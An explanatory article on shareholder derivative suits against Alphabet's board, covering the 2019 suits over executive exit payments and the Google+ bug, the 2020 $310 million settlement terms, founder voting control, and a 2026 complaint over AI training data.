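# Shareholder derivative lawsuits against Alphabet's board: the 2020 misconduct settlement and oversight claims over AI risk

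## What is a derivative suit, and why use one against a company its founders control?

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on a company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. The shareholder starts the case and finds the lawyers, but the claim and any money recovered belong to the company. American law allows this because directors decide whether a company sues, and they rarely choose to sue themselves.

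Shareholders of Alphabet, the parent company of Google, have filed derivative suits repeatedly. In 2019 they sued its leaders over exit payments to executives accused of sexual misconduct, and over a data bug in Google+, the company's social network. A 2020 settlement ended those cases, and Alphabet promised to change its governance and spend $310 million on diversity and workplace programs. Another group of shareholders sued over antitrust violations and settled in 2025. In November 2026 the subject turned to artificial intelligence. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, reported on a derivative complaint in California federal court alleging that the board had ignored warnings about the unlawful training of AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints.

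### Whose claim, and whose money

In a derivative suit, the company is the injured party and any recovery goes to it, so shareholders gain only through the value of their stock. In a securities class action, investors who bought a company's stock during a set period sue over their own losses, typically claiming the company misled them, and any recovery goes to those investors.

In May 2026 a federal judge let investors proceed as a class in a suit against Alphabet over Google's advertising auctions, and some of the same practices were also behind a derivative settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investors Get Class Status in Suit Over Google Ads* (2026). The class covers people who bought Class A or Class C shares between September 15, 2020 and January 23, 2023, and they may share in any recovery, according to *Pending Class Action Lawsuit Involving the Purchase and/or Acquisition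 of Alphabet Inc* (2026) from Pomerantz, the law firm representing them. In the 2020 derivative settlement, by contrast, the lawyers for the two sides told shareholders that there was no claim form because the benefits would go to Alphabet and no individual would receive a payment, according to Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Actions* (2020).

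A press article reposted by Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that led the 2019 litigation, argues that derivative suits are better than class actions for shareholders as a whole. It reasons that shareholders outside the class end up funding the payment to those inside it, whereas management and directors pay in a derivative suit. Management and directors do sometimes pay, but in the 2020 settlement Alphabet promised to spend $310 million of its own money over up to ten years, and the terms in the court's notice include no payment by any director or executive.

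### A small case from start to finish

Suppose a ferry company has 1,000 shares and Nora owns ten of them. The board gives a departing manager $1 million, although its own inquiry had found that he took bribes from a fuel supplier. Nora bears 1% of the loss, or $10,000, but only as a shareholder. The claim belongs to the company because the company lost the money.

The claim rests on *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Care means, roughly, informing themselves and thinking before they decide. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own and acting in good faith. If the directors paid off a man they knew to be corrupt in order to spare themselves embarrassment, they may have breached their duty of loyalty.

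Because the board normally decides what the company sues over, Nora must send it a *demand*, a request that the company bring the claim itself, before her case can go to trial. She can skip this step if she can show that the board could not decide the request impartially, an exception lawyers call demand futility. In 2019, six Alphabet shareholders sent demands to the board, while others sued without asking. The defendants argued that neither group had met the conditions for suing in the company's name.

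The ferry company's board now appoints a *special litigation committee* of two directors who joined after the payment, and gives them the board's full power over the claim. They can pursue it, settle it or ask the court to end it. This lets a company with conflicted directors still make its own decision, but judges examine the committee members' independence because they sit on the same board as the people they are investigating. After six months of interviews and reading emails, the committee concludes that a trial would cost more than it would bring in, and proposes a settlement.

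Under the settlement, the directors' insurer pays the company $300,000. The board also accepts *governance terms*, which are promises to change committees, policies or reporting. In this case, for five years a committee of outside directors must approve every exit payment above $100,000. In return the directors get a *release*, the part of a settlement that bars future suits over the same facts. Once a judge approves the deal, no other shareholder can sue on the company's behalf over that $1 million, but the release does not protect the board if it pays off another crooked manager next year. Alphabet's 2020 release worked the same way on a larger scale. It covered the claims that shareholders had brought for the company and any others they could have brought on the same facts, known or unknown, but not claims over what the defendants did after the settlement took effect.

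Nora gets no check, because the $300,000 goes back to the company. Her 1% of it is worth $3,000 on paper, which would not cover a week of a litigator's time. Her lawyers have worked in the hope of a fee, which the judge must approve. Without that prospect, few small shareholders could bring such a case. In the 2025 antitrust settlement, which gave shareholders no payout, their attorneys planned to request up to $80 million in fees and expenses, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Google to spend $500 million on compliance overhaul in antitrust case* (2025).

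### Why Delaware law applies in a California courtroom

Delaware law sets the duties of Alphabet's directors because Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, even though its headquarters are in Mountain View, California, and most of the 2019 suits began in California courts. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. Without this rule, directors of a large company, which has shareholders in every state, could face fifty different standards of loyalty and learn which one applied only after a plaintiff had chosen a court.

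Shareholders brought the 2019 litigation in three courts at once: California state court, the federal court for Northern California, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes. All three would have applied Delaware law to decide whether the directors had breached their duties, because Alphabet is incorporated there. A plaintiff who sues in California still gets California's judges and procedure. Delaware law also doesn't govern every claim. The plaintiffs in federal court added alleged violations of federal securities law, which applies wherever a company is incorporated.

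Alphabet's agreements with its directors and executive officers require it to indemnify them (to cover their legal costs and liabilities) "to the fullest extent permitted by Delaware law," according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

### The founders' votes

Alphabet has three kinds of stock. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten, and a Class C share carries none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B. Alphabet reported that Page held 27.4% of the total voting power and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% together, on April 6, 2026, the record date for that year's annual meeting.

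Their ownership is far smaller than their vote. By the same figures, the two men hold about 11% of the Class A and Class B shares combined, and less of the company once Class C shares are counted. The asset manager BlackRock had about 357 million voting shares at its last filing, nearly as many as Brin's 359 million, but held 2.5% of the vote.

Alphabet's two founders together hold 52.7% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot replace a director whom both founders want to keep. All ten directors stand for election every year, and under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* a nominee needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting to win. A nominee backed by both founders would therefore win even if every other shareholder voted against. Shareholders can also remove a director with or without cause, but this takes a majority too, so outside investors need at least one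 founder's help. Neither founder has a majority alone, so this control depends on the two voting together.

The founders' majority is also unlikely to erode by accident. Immediately after Alphabet sold new stock in June 2026, Class B shares still held about 58.83% of the votes, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). That was about a tenth of a point less than before. To push the founders below half, the company would have to issue roughly 750 million more Class A shares, worth more than $260 billion at that offering's price. The founders would lose their joint majority if they sold about 70 million of their 748 million shares, because a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it.

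Investors have tried to change the voting structure through shareholder proposals. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from a network of institutional investors, includes a proposal for the board to move to one vote per share within seven years or another period it could justify. But the founders can vote down such a proposal by themselves. At the annual meeting on June 5, 2026, the board opposed all ten shareholder proposals, and all of them failed.

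Shareholders can sue without winning a vote. The plaintiffs in 2019 included a pension plan for pipe-trades workers in Northern California, a Teamsters pension fund, the Swedish state pension fund AP7 and a number of individuals. Together they had nowhere near enough votes to unseat a director, but they sued Page and Brin by name and obtained internal board documents, a mediation and eventually a settlement. According to the article on Cohen Milstein's website, a settlement can also address more issues than a ballot proposal, which has to keep to a narrow issue to get past the Securities and Exchange Commission.

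Founder control still matters, because the founders' votes elect the directors who receive a demand and from whom the board picks a special litigation committee. One issue the two sides fight over, well before any trial, is whether those directors can judge a claim against the founders.

### What a court will not do

If a shareholder wins a judgment in a derivative suit, the court usually orders the directors to compensate the company for its loss or hand over what they gained. It can also cancel or forbid a transaction. Courts do not normally order a company to set up a new committee, change what its board must review or appoint a particular kind of director, because Delaware law leaves the running of a company to its board.

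Governance changes therefore come from bargaining between the parties, subject to a judge's approval. In 2020 the California court had to decide whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and adequate, and in the best interests of Alphabet and its shareholders. It could reject the settlement, but the parties had written the terms. In the 2025 settlement, the shareholders' lawyers negotiated for a standalone board committee on risk and compliance, Google denied wrongdoing, and the agreement went to a federal judge for approval, as Profit by Pakistan Today reported. The board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. In his letter to shareholders the following spring, the board's chair, John Hennessy, presented the committee as a sign of the directors' commitment to oversight and did not mention the lawsuit.

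What shareholders can get in a settlement negotiation depends a good deal on how much the defendants fear losing. A Caremark claim, the Delaware claim for failed oversight, requires bad faith, so showing weak supervision is not enough. The article on Cohen Milstein's website understates this burden when it says the plaintiffs against Alphabet "simply had to prove" that the board's oversight was ineffective. They did not prove even that, because the case settled before trial. A board with good reason to expect a dismissal has little reason to offer much, except to end the expense and publicity.

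An ordinary settlement also cannot take away the founders' votes. Directors can promise a new committee on their own authority, but removing the ten votes on a Class B share would require a charter amendment approved by the Class B holders. Page and Brin own 89.4% of that class.

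## What did the 2019 suits allege, and how did they end in a settlement?

On October 25, 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package after its own investigation had found a sexual misconduct allegation against him credible. A week later, employees walked out of Google offices around the world. The shareholders' *Consolidated Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2019) puts the number of employees at 20,000, while *Google Reaches $310 Million Settlement In Misconduct Case* (Bergen, 2020) reports thousands.

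Earlier that month, on October 8, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google found a bug in Google+ in March 2018 that had exposed users' private data to outside developers, and that the company decided not to disclose it. The suits that began in January 2019 covered both scandals.

Most of the detail about these events comes from the shareholders' side. Their complaint cites Alphabet's own committee minutes and emails by page number for the payments, but relies mostly on the Journal for the Google+ bug. The directors and officers denied any wrongdoing, and because the cases settled before trial, no court decided which allegations were true.

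### The payments to Rubin and Singhal

Rubin sold Android to Google in 2005 and ran it until 2013. According to the Times's account, which the plaintiffs adopted, a woman on the Android team who had been in a relationship with him said he coerced her into oral sex at a hotel in March 2013. She complained to the company in 2014.

The plaintiffs used company documents to trace Rubin's pay that year. In April the board's Leadership Development and Compensation Committee offered him a salary of $650,000 and a bonus target of 250%. Rubin waited to accept until he could speak with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. In August, while the investigation was under way, Page proposed stock grants worth $150 million. A Google employee emailed the committee for its approval on August 4, two days before the grants were to take effect, and again on August 14, after they had taken effect. About two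 weeks later the committee's three members, John Doerr, Ram Shriram and Paul Otellini, each replied "I approve." The plaintiffs alleged that the members held no meeting and reviewed nothing beyond the email, though Doerr noted that he had discussed the matter with Page.

The committee met on October 22, 2014, to approve Rubin's exit terms. He would get $90 million in cash over four years and extra time to repay a $14 million company loan for a beach house in Japan. According to a summary prepared for the committee's next meeting, the cash depended on his keeping to a non-compete agreement, and he also lost $173 million in unvested stock, so on paper he gave up more than he received. The plaintiffs argued that he had no right to any of it, because his August stock would not start to vest until July 2015 and Google could have fired him for cause, paid him nothing and called in the loan. The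 $173 million presumably included the $150 million from August, in which case most of what he lost was stock Google had granted him during the investigation.

The committee's papers recorded that Rubin had resigned to start a hardware incubator. Page publicly wished him well, and Google later invested in his next venture. In April 2015 Laszlo Bock, Google's head of personnel, signed changes to the severance terms and told the committee about them 19 days later. The committee asked management for advance notice in future.

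In 2015 an employee said that Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search business, had groped her at an off-site event. Google found her claim credible although there were no witnesses. On January 10, 2016, Bock emailed the compensation committee to request approval for a separation payment of $35 million to $45 million. Two members approved it by one-line email within hours. According to the committee's papers, Singhal was leaving "to focus on philanthropic activities."

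The $45 million was the most Singhal could receive, because it was to be paid in yearly installments that depended on his not joining a competitor. He joined Uber within a year. *Joint Declaration of Francis A. Bottini, Jr. and Julie Goldsmith Reiser* (2020), a sworn statement by the plaintiffs' two lead lawyers, puts the amount he received at $15 million. By their figures, the two men cost Google $105 million rather than $135 million.

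The plaintiffs alleged that both payments were part of a wider pattern of discrimination. Drawing on a separate class action by female employees and a Labor Department audit, they alleged that Google put women in lower pay bands than comparable men and promoted them more slowly. Some of their claims were guesses, such as the suggestion that the scandal had forced former chief executive Eric Schmidt off the board in 2019, which they based on little more than the timing.

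### The Google+ bug

From 2015 until March 2018, a fault in Google+ let outside apps read profile data that users had marked as private. Google found in its own tests that the fault had exposed the data of 496,951 users to as many as 438 apps. The data included names, email addresses, birth dates and occupations, but no passwords or financial information.

According to the Journal, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo warning that disclosure would likely trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. An internal committee decided not to notify users, and Pichai knew of the plan. When the story came out, Google said it had found no evidence that any developer had misused the data. The plaintiffs pointed out that Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks and so could not have known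 whether any had.

Google was also under a 20-year consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. It had signed the decree in 2011 to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and had paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating it. The plaintiffs alleged that hiding the bug was probably another violation, which would mean Google had broken the law and not only shown poor judgment.

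The plaintiffs had much weaker evidence against the directors on the Google+ bug than on the payments. They alleged that the board "actively concealed" the bug in March 2018, but they inferred this largely from the audit committee's formal responsibility for data privacy. The one board document they cited on the point refers to the Journal's coverage of Google+, so it probably dates from around October and is weak evidence of what directors knew in March.

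### Mostly a case about decisions

Members of the board had approved the payments to Rubin and Singhal, so the payments were not a failure of oversight, which is the subject of a Caremark claim. In the *Consolidated Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, the plaintiffs themselves called the board's actions on Rubin "active and conscious decisions, not failures to act."

The plaintiffs framed it this way because of the *business judgment rule*, under which courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. The one-line emails helped their case because they suggested that the committee had approved $150 million without informing itself. As Bottini and Reiser acknowledged, the plaintiffs also had to prove a claim for which Alphabet could not indemnify, or reimburse, the directors. In practice that meant showing disloyalty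 or bad faith, not just carelessness.

Parts of the complaint resembled an oversight claim. The plaintiffs alleged that the directors had ignored signs of a hostile workplace for years, and that the audit committee had failed to ensure that the company obeyed privacy law. But their best documents concerned the payouts, where they could name who had approved what and on which day. Shareholders who allege that directors neglected a risk, including a risk from AI, usually have no such documents.

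### Three courts and a stack of documents

Several of the shareholders began with *books-and-records demands*, which are requests to inspect company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. (Delaware narrowed this right in 2025.) Alphabet responded by handing over committee minutes, board papers, drafts of its policies on workplace relationships, executives' termination agreements and directors' questionnaires about their business ties. The lawyers who became co-lead counsel reviewed 1,900 pages, without which they would have had little more than press reports.

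The Northern California pipe-trades pension plan and the Teamsters fund filed the first suit on January 9, 2019, in state court in San Mateo County. James Martin, an individual shareholder who had already obtained company records, sued there the next day. Others filed in Santa Clara County, and the San Mateo cases soon moved there. Four New York City retirement funds sued in Delaware, then refiled in California at the end of April and asked to lead the litigation.

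On May 16, 2019, the Santa Clara court combined the California cases and named the pipe-trades plan, the Teamsters fund and Martin as lead plaintiffs, with their law firms, Bottini & Bottini and Cohen Milstein, as lead counsel. The Swedish fund AP7 kept a separate complaint for the time being. AP7 had asked the board to sue before filing its case, while the lead plaintiffs claimed that asking would have been futile. The New York City funds, which had lost their bid to lead the case, dropped out in November.

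The lead plaintiffs filed their consolidated complaint on August 16, 2019, with four claims:

- breach of fiduciary duty, over the payments, the workplace culture and the hidden bug;
- unjust enrichment, meaning that defendants had kept money they had no right to;
- corporate waste, meaning spending that served no valid business purpose;
- abuse of control, meaning misuse of the defendants' power over the company.

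Other shareholders filed five suits in federal court between January and March 2019, adding claims under securities law. A federal judge put them on hold in February 2020 until the California case was over. In Delaware, a pension fund for firefighters in Irving, Texas, sued in May 2019. The defendants asked the Court of Chancery to halt that case in favor of the California one, and on July 1 the court refused. Three weeks later a committee of Alphabet's board asked for a pause so it could finish investigating, and the court agreed.

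As far as the case histories show in the lawyers' declaration and the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement*, which the parties signed in August 2020, no court ruled on whether any of the complaints was legally strong enough to go forward. The rulings listed there concern which cases to combine, who would lead and which suits to pause. In California, the defendants would normally have answered the complaint with a *demurrer*, a request to dismiss the case because its allegations do not amount to a valid claim. The two sides repeatedly agreed to postpone that step, first for the committee's investigation and then for settlement talks. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the judge to approve the deal, they listed losing on a demurrer among the risks they had avoided. The settlement therefore set no precedent on whether their theory was sound.

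### The committee that investigated its own board

Alphabet's board voted on February 28, 2019, to set up a special litigation committee and completed the formalities in April. Its two members were Roger Ferguson and Ann Mather, both outside directors. The board gave them its full authority over the derivative claims, and they hired the law firms Cravath, Swaine & Moore and Abrams & Bayliss as their own counsel.

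Ferguson and Mather were also defendants. The board had determined that both were independent and disinterested "in all respects," but the plaintiffs accused them, as members of the audit committee, of failing to prevent violations of the law and of the consent decree. Mather was already a director in 2014, and the plaintiffs alleged that she had received reports on the Rubin investigation and had agreed with the other directors that Page should ask Rubin to resign. Ferguson does not appear in the complaint's list of the 2014 board. Neither sat on the compensation committee when it approved the Rubin and Singhal packages, which counts in their favor, but Mather still had to judge a claim that she had taken part in a cover-up.

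From about May to December 2019, Cravath reviewed emails, board papers and other company documents for the committee and interviewed current and former directors and employees. On December 9, it wrote to the shareholders' lawyers, saying the committee had concluded that pursuing the claims was not in Alphabet's interest but that all sides should try to resolve them through mediation.

A company can think a lawsuit against its directors is not worth bringing and still want to end it. The committee later cited the strengths and weaknesses of the claims and defenses, the cost and uncertainty of litigation, the harm to the reputation of Alphabet and its employees, and the benefits of the settlement. A single mediation could also produce one release covering suits in three courts and the demands sent to the board. By January 2020 the committee had already approved workplace changes that it was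 ready to include in any settlement, so Alphabet could offer the plaintiffs measures that its own review had recommended.

The committee's conclusion also put pressure on the plaintiffs. Bottini and Reiser wrote that if the committee had asked a judge to dismiss the case, the plaintiffs would have had to show that it lacked independence or had not investigated reasonably. This may overstate the plaintiffs' burden, since Delaware courts normally make the committee prove that it was independent and investigated reasonably. Mather's position would have given the plaintiffs grounds to challenge the committee, but they settled without having to do so. What they learned about the committee came largely from its own counsel, Cravath. In January 2020, Cravath spent several hours presenting its findings orally to the shareholders' lawyers. In June, after the outline of a deal was in place, the lead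 lawyers interviewed one Cravath attorney about the committee's process and independence.

### From mediation to a deal

The two sides met in San Francisco on January 22 and 23, 2020, with James Kleinberg, a retired judge, as mediator. He split the negotiators into two working groups so that the many law firms did not all have to bargain at once. The groups met again in Palo Alto in February. The Delaware plaintiff's lawyers sent their own proposals separately. On April 20 nearly all the parties signed a memorandum of understanding, and one remaining shareholder joined later. After that, the plaintiffs' lawyers were able to review another 5,300 pages of documents to confirm that the terms were fair. They signed the final contract on August 20 and asked the court for preliminary approval on September 25. The two sides began negotiating the lawyers' fees only after they had signed.

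The plaintiffs agreed to the outline of a settlement after seeing the 1,900 pages, material from the company's and the committee's presentations, and some further policies, but before questioning any witness at trial. This was probably reasonable given the odds, since their lawyers knew of only one other derivative suit in the country over sexual misconduct and its concealment that had got past the demand requirement.

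Bottini and Reiser estimated that a court might realistically award Alphabet between $50 million and $65 million on the misconduct claims, less than the headlines suggested. They expected the defendants to argue that the payments to Rubin and Singhal had bought promises not to compete, and any legitimate business purpose defeats a claim of waste. Two people with first-hand knowledge of the pay decisions had died, including Otellini of the compensation committee. The plaintiffs also wanted damages over $222 million in stock that David Drummond, Alphabet's former chief legal officer, had sold while under investigation for misconduct. He could reply that the stock had vested and was his to sell.

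The plaintiffs considered the Google+ claim even weaker. In their complaint, they had cited a $35 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after the story broke. By the time they settled, they saw the $7.5 million that Google had agreed to pay in a class action by users as their strongest item of damages. Regulators' inquiries had ended without fines, and a judge had dismissed a securities suit over the same events, although an appeals court later revived part of it.

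These lawyers were asking a judge to approve their own deal, so they had an incentive to make a trial look risky and the settlement look generous. They compared their damages estimate with the $310 million in the settlement, but damages would have been paid to Alphabet, while the $310 million was money Alphabet promised to spend. Still, the weaknesses they listed in their case are specific enough to take seriously, and most would have hurt it if the defendants had raised them.

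### What made Alphabet act?

The company started to change before shareholders sued. On November 8, 2018, a week after the walkout, Google announced that it would stop forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration. It also promised to improve its investigations and to lower the performance ratings of employees who refused harassment training. On November 28, six weeks before the first derivative suit, the board set up a committee to oversee a full review of the company's policies on sexual misconduct, including how it decided on terminations and severance. Alphabet hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review.

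The walkout and press coverage were mostly responsible for these steps. The plaintiffs themselves wrote that the board had acted after the walkout and "under significant public pressure," though they called the steps small and inadequate. Shareholders had also not yet seen the documents that made their case strong. They relied on the Times for much of what they knew about Rubin's conduct and on the Journal for nearly everything they knew about Google+.

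It is harder to say who deserves credit for the workplace changes that followed. The special litigation committee took over the WilmerHale review in 2019 and extended it to retaliation and equal pay. The shareholders had complained about both, but so had employees. Organizers of the walkout said that Google had punished them for it, and more than a thousand employees staged a sit-in over retaliation in May 2019. Female employees were already suing over pay. The committee approved its workplace changes before the mediation, and the shareholders mostly accepted them, with revisions to some, according to the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement*. Many of the settlement's measures therefore began as Alphabet's own proposals, and the company could count measures it had already carried out toward its obligations.

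In the settlement, Alphabet acknowledged that the shareholders and their lawyers had been "a substantial and material factor" in its decision to adopt or keep the agreed measures. This is weak evidence of why the company acted. The acknowledgment helped the lawyers, whose claim to a fee rested on the benefits they had brought to Alphabet, and the defendants gave up little by including it. Because it covers measures that Alphabet only kept, it also credits the suits with policies that Google had introduced before any shareholder sued.

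The suits did achieve some things that the walkout had not. During the negotiations, the parties agreed to create a diversity advisory council with members from inside and outside the company, and to make further governance changes. Alphabet committed by contract to keep the main measures for at least five years. The plaintiffs also revealed how the board had handled the payments, including Page's $150 million proposal and the emails approving it.

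Shareholders also sought changes by ballot in the same period, without success. In June 2019, an investment group proposed giving a rank-and-file employee a seat on Alphabet's board. The company recommended a vote against it, and the proposal failed, with the founders holding 51% of the votes.

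## What did Alphabet promise in 2020, and what came of it?

Alphabet promised to give its directors more information about misconduct, tighten Google's rules on harassment and exit pay, set up a diversity advisory council and spend $310 million. The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* sets out these terms, and a California judge gave them final approval in November 2020. The settlement did not give employees a board seat or require any director to step down.

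### More reports to the board

Under the new rules, the board's compensation committee had to tell the full board whenever Google found that a senior executive had committed serious sexual misconduct or retaliation. It had to report the substantiated complaints, the underlying allegations, any corrective action and its own decision on the person's pay, then report on that pay for three more years. The rule covered top executives, senior vice presidents, country managers, site leads and heads of business units. The committee would also receive figures on harassment, discrimination and retaliation claims and report them to the board once a year.

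The audit committee became the Audit and Compliance Committee. The board agreed to add legal compliance and data privacy to its charter, and the committee had to hold four separate meetings a year on compliance. Google's heads of compliance and investigations got a formal line to the committee for raising concerns about senior executives. Google also agreed to have a "rapid response" team for certain cases involving senior executives and for the most serious allegations, such as sexual assault. Every quarter, the committee was to receive updates on those cases and report to the full board on compliance. Google would tell employees that they could report allegations against top executives directly to the committee.

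Whether such reports would have changed anything in 2014 depends on whose account is right. The plaintiffs alleged that most of the directors agreed that Page should ask Rubin to resign. If so, the board already had the essential information and used it badly, which more reports would not have fixed. But according to the Superior Court of California's *Order After Hearing on October 22, 2020* (2020), the special litigation committee found no indication that anyone had briefed the audit committee or the full board on the harassment investigations at the time. On that account, the new reports closed a real gap in what the board was told. The committee also conceded that the directors should ideally have had more information about the investigation when they set Rubin's pay.

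The special litigation committee saw no legal violation in management's decision not to tell the board about the Google+ bug sooner. It concluded that the board would hear about a similar bug if one occurred again, because Alphabet had improved its privacy reporting since 2018. In the settlement, Google promised to update how its legal and finance staff judge how serious an incident is, using hypothetical scenarios to determine which incidents they must report to the audit committee. The settlement itself set no threshold, so Google's staff would still decide which incidents to report to the directors.

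Alphabet promised much less about who sits on the board. The nominating committee had to review committee memberships every year and consider rotating the committees' chairs every three years, but it could always decide not to rotate them. It would also keep its existing practice of considering women and people of color among the candidates for new board seats. Directors would take harassment training and, every other year, training in their fiduciary duties.

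### Rules on harassment and exit pay

Before the settlement, Google had stopped requiring employees to take employment disputes to private arbitration. Alphabet now extended this change to its other subsidiaries for disputes over harassment, discrimination and retaliation. Google agreed to ask its suppliers of contract labor to review their own arbitration policies, but the suppliers did not have to change them. Google also agreed to keep limiting the secrecy terms in its harassment and retaliation settlements, so that employees who settled could still talk about what happened to them, and to encourage Alphabet's other subsidiaries to do the same.

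Google agreed to spell out whom its policy on workplace relationships covered, which relationships it allowed and what employees had to disclose. It also agreed to make clear that it could reconsider a relationship it had previously permitted. Although the plaintiffs had accused several top executives of dating people they supervised, the settlement contains no outright ban on managers doing so and leaves that decision to Google's policy.

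The rules on exit pay most directly addressed the main complaint in the lawsuits. Google said that it already paid no severance to anyone it fired for sexual harassment, sexual misconduct or retaliation, and promised to continue that policy. It also promised not to pay severance to employees who left while under investigation for such conduct, or to speed up the vesting of their stock (the point at which they come to own it). If management believed that extraordinary circumstances required an exception on severance, the board had to review the case first. Google could still pay money it legally owed.

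These rules cover an executive who resigns during an investigation, but they apply less clearly to Rubin's case. According to the plaintiffs, Google finished its investigation and found the allegation against him credible, and Page then asked him to resign. The agreement bars severance for anyone Google "terminated" for misconduct, but it does not specify whether a requested resignation counts. Google could argue that such a resignation doesn't count, though it would have trouble defending that reading in public. The rules also do not forbid new stock grants to people under investigation, like the $150 million grant that Page proposed for Rubin in August 2014. For such grants, Google promised only to formalize its procedure for ensuring that the people who decide on pay and promotion know about misconduct.

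In the settlement, Google also agreed that employees could not change their 10b5-1 plans after learning they were under investigation for misconduct. Executives often use these plans, which schedule stock sales in advance, to protect themselves against accusations of insider trading. The rule might not have stopped Drummond, the former chief legal officer, whose $222 million in stock sales the plaintiffs had attacked. According to the special litigation committee's chronology, he changed his plan on August 19, 2019, before the committee began investigating him in early September.

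Most of the remaining workplace terms concern procedure. Google would create one committee to review proposed punishments and another to make the final decision in certain cases. For two years, human resources staff would check in every six months with people who had complained of harassment, discrimination or retaliation, unless they declined. Google would review complainants' performance ratings for signs of retaliation, train managers and investigators, and penalize managers whose teams persistently skipped training. It had substantially finished revising its written policies before the negotiations ended.

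### The advisory council

In their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion* (2020), the plaintiffs' lawyers, Bottini, Chang, Beste and colleagues, called the Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Advisory Council one of the settlement's most important features. The council was to oversee the workplace and governance measures. Alphabet and the lead lawyers jointly chose three outside members: Nancy Gertner, Grace Speights and Fred Alvarez. Gertner was a retired judge and Harvard Law School professor, and Alvarez had served on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, according to Abril's *Alphabet to fund $310 million diversity initiative to settle sexual misconduct lawsuit* (2020).

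The other members were Melonie Parker, Google's chief diversity officer; Kent Walker, its chief legal officer; and Jen Fitzpatrick, a senior vice president. Pichai also served for the first year, so insiders outnumbered outsiders four to three at first, and the two groups were equal after that.

The council could ask for data, hire consultants and lawyers at Alphabet's expense, and send written reports to Pichai and the board's compensation committee every quarter for the first three years. The reports had to include management's responses to its recommendations and say whether the members had any serious unresolved disagreements. The outside members could meet on their own. If one of them left, the remaining outside members would propose three candidates, and the compensation committee would pick one or ask for more names.

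These are decent protections for a minority of outsiders, but the council could only make recommendations, which Alphabet had no duty to accept. It had a right only to aggregated data, so it could not insist on seeing a particular executive's file. Its members also depended on the company for their pay, and the public would hear from the council through an annual update that Parker, an executive, wrote on its behalf.

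### The $310 million

Alphabet agreed to "cause to be spent a total of $310 million" over up to ten years. The money would go to programs in four areas:

- widening the pool of technologists, for example through computer science education;
- hiring, promoting and keeping people from underrepresented groups, especially at Google;
- building respectful and inclusive workplaces;
- helping underrepresented groups succeed in business and in the technology industry.

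Alphabet kept control of the money, chose the programs and could spend the money on its own staff and operations. The agreement did not split the total among the four areas or set a minimum for any year.

The agreement also did not require the spending to be new. The plaintiffs themselves had alleged that Alphabet already took part in many diversity programs. The agreement set no baseline, such as Google's 2019 spending, above which money would start to count, so Alphabet could count existing programs that fell within the four areas. It is impossible to tell from the terms how much of the $310 million was additional, and any amount from zero to the full sum would satisfy them.

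Spread evenly over ten years, the commitment comes to $31 million a year. That is less than 0.02% of Alphabet's 2020 revenue of about $182.5 billion, and about a third of Rubin's exit package. Because money paid later is worth less than money paid today, ten yearly payments of $31 million are worth about $239 million at the outset, assuming a 5% interest rate.

These comparisons give reason to doubt that the money was a penalty or a deterrent, since a company of Alphabet's size could easily absorb the cost and also benefited from whatever the programs achieved. They are little evidence of whether the programs were useful, because a program for computer science students can do a great deal with $31 million.

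Parker, as chief diversity officer, was responsible for tracking the money. She had to report once a year to the compensation committee and the advisory council on what Alphabet had spent and planned to spend. Google's annual diversity report would include a "high-level summary" of ways Google had used the funds, but the agreement did not require Google to publish dollar amounts.

### What the plaintiffs wanted and what they got

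In their complaint, the plaintiffs criticized the changes Google made after the 2018 walkout for applying only to the future. Google had no plan to recover money from the executives it had paid, and had not punished the directors who approved the payments. The settlement has the same limits.

| What the plaintiffs complained of or sought | What the settlement provided |
|---|---|
| Google had not tried to recover pay from executives after credible accusations | No repayment, but limits on future severance and stock vesting |
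| Directors who approved the payouts faced no sanction | No payment, resignation or admission, and a release from further claims |
| Damages for Alphabet over the payouts and Drummond's stock sales | No damages, but a promise by Alphabet to spend $310 million |
| The compensation committee approved pay without informing itself | A formal procedure to tell it about misconduct, and reports to the full board |
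| Managers hid the Google+ bug | Data privacy in the audit committee's charter, and a revised process for reporting incidents |
| Forced arbitration kept complaints out of public view | An end to it at Alphabet's other subsidiaries for harassment, discrimination and retaliation |

The plaintiffs did better on the procedural complaints, in the lower half of the table, than on those about money and personal responsibility. Two new directors, Robin Washington and Frances Arnold, had joined the board before the settlement. The plaintiffs' lawyers listed their appointments among the changes that followed the walkout and the suits, but the agreement did not require Alphabet to appoint anyone.

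No individual defendant, including Page, Brin and the members of the compensation committee, had to pay anything under the settlement. Rubin and Singhal kept their exit payments. The plaintiffs' lawyers agreed to seek their fees only from Alphabet and its insurers. The suits were brought on Alphabet's behalf, but the settlement left the company with spending commitments and a legal bill.

### Why the judge approved it

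Judge Brian Walsh of the Santa Clara court gave the settlement preliminary approval on October 22, 2020. A judge must review a derivative settlement because it ends claims brought on the company's behalf, and most shareholders are not represented in the negotiations. Under California law, the parties must show that the terms are fair and reasonable. The judge presumes they are fair if the parties bargained at arm's length, experienced lawyers investigated enough to judge the claims, and few shareholders object. Even then, the judge must weigh the evidence independently.

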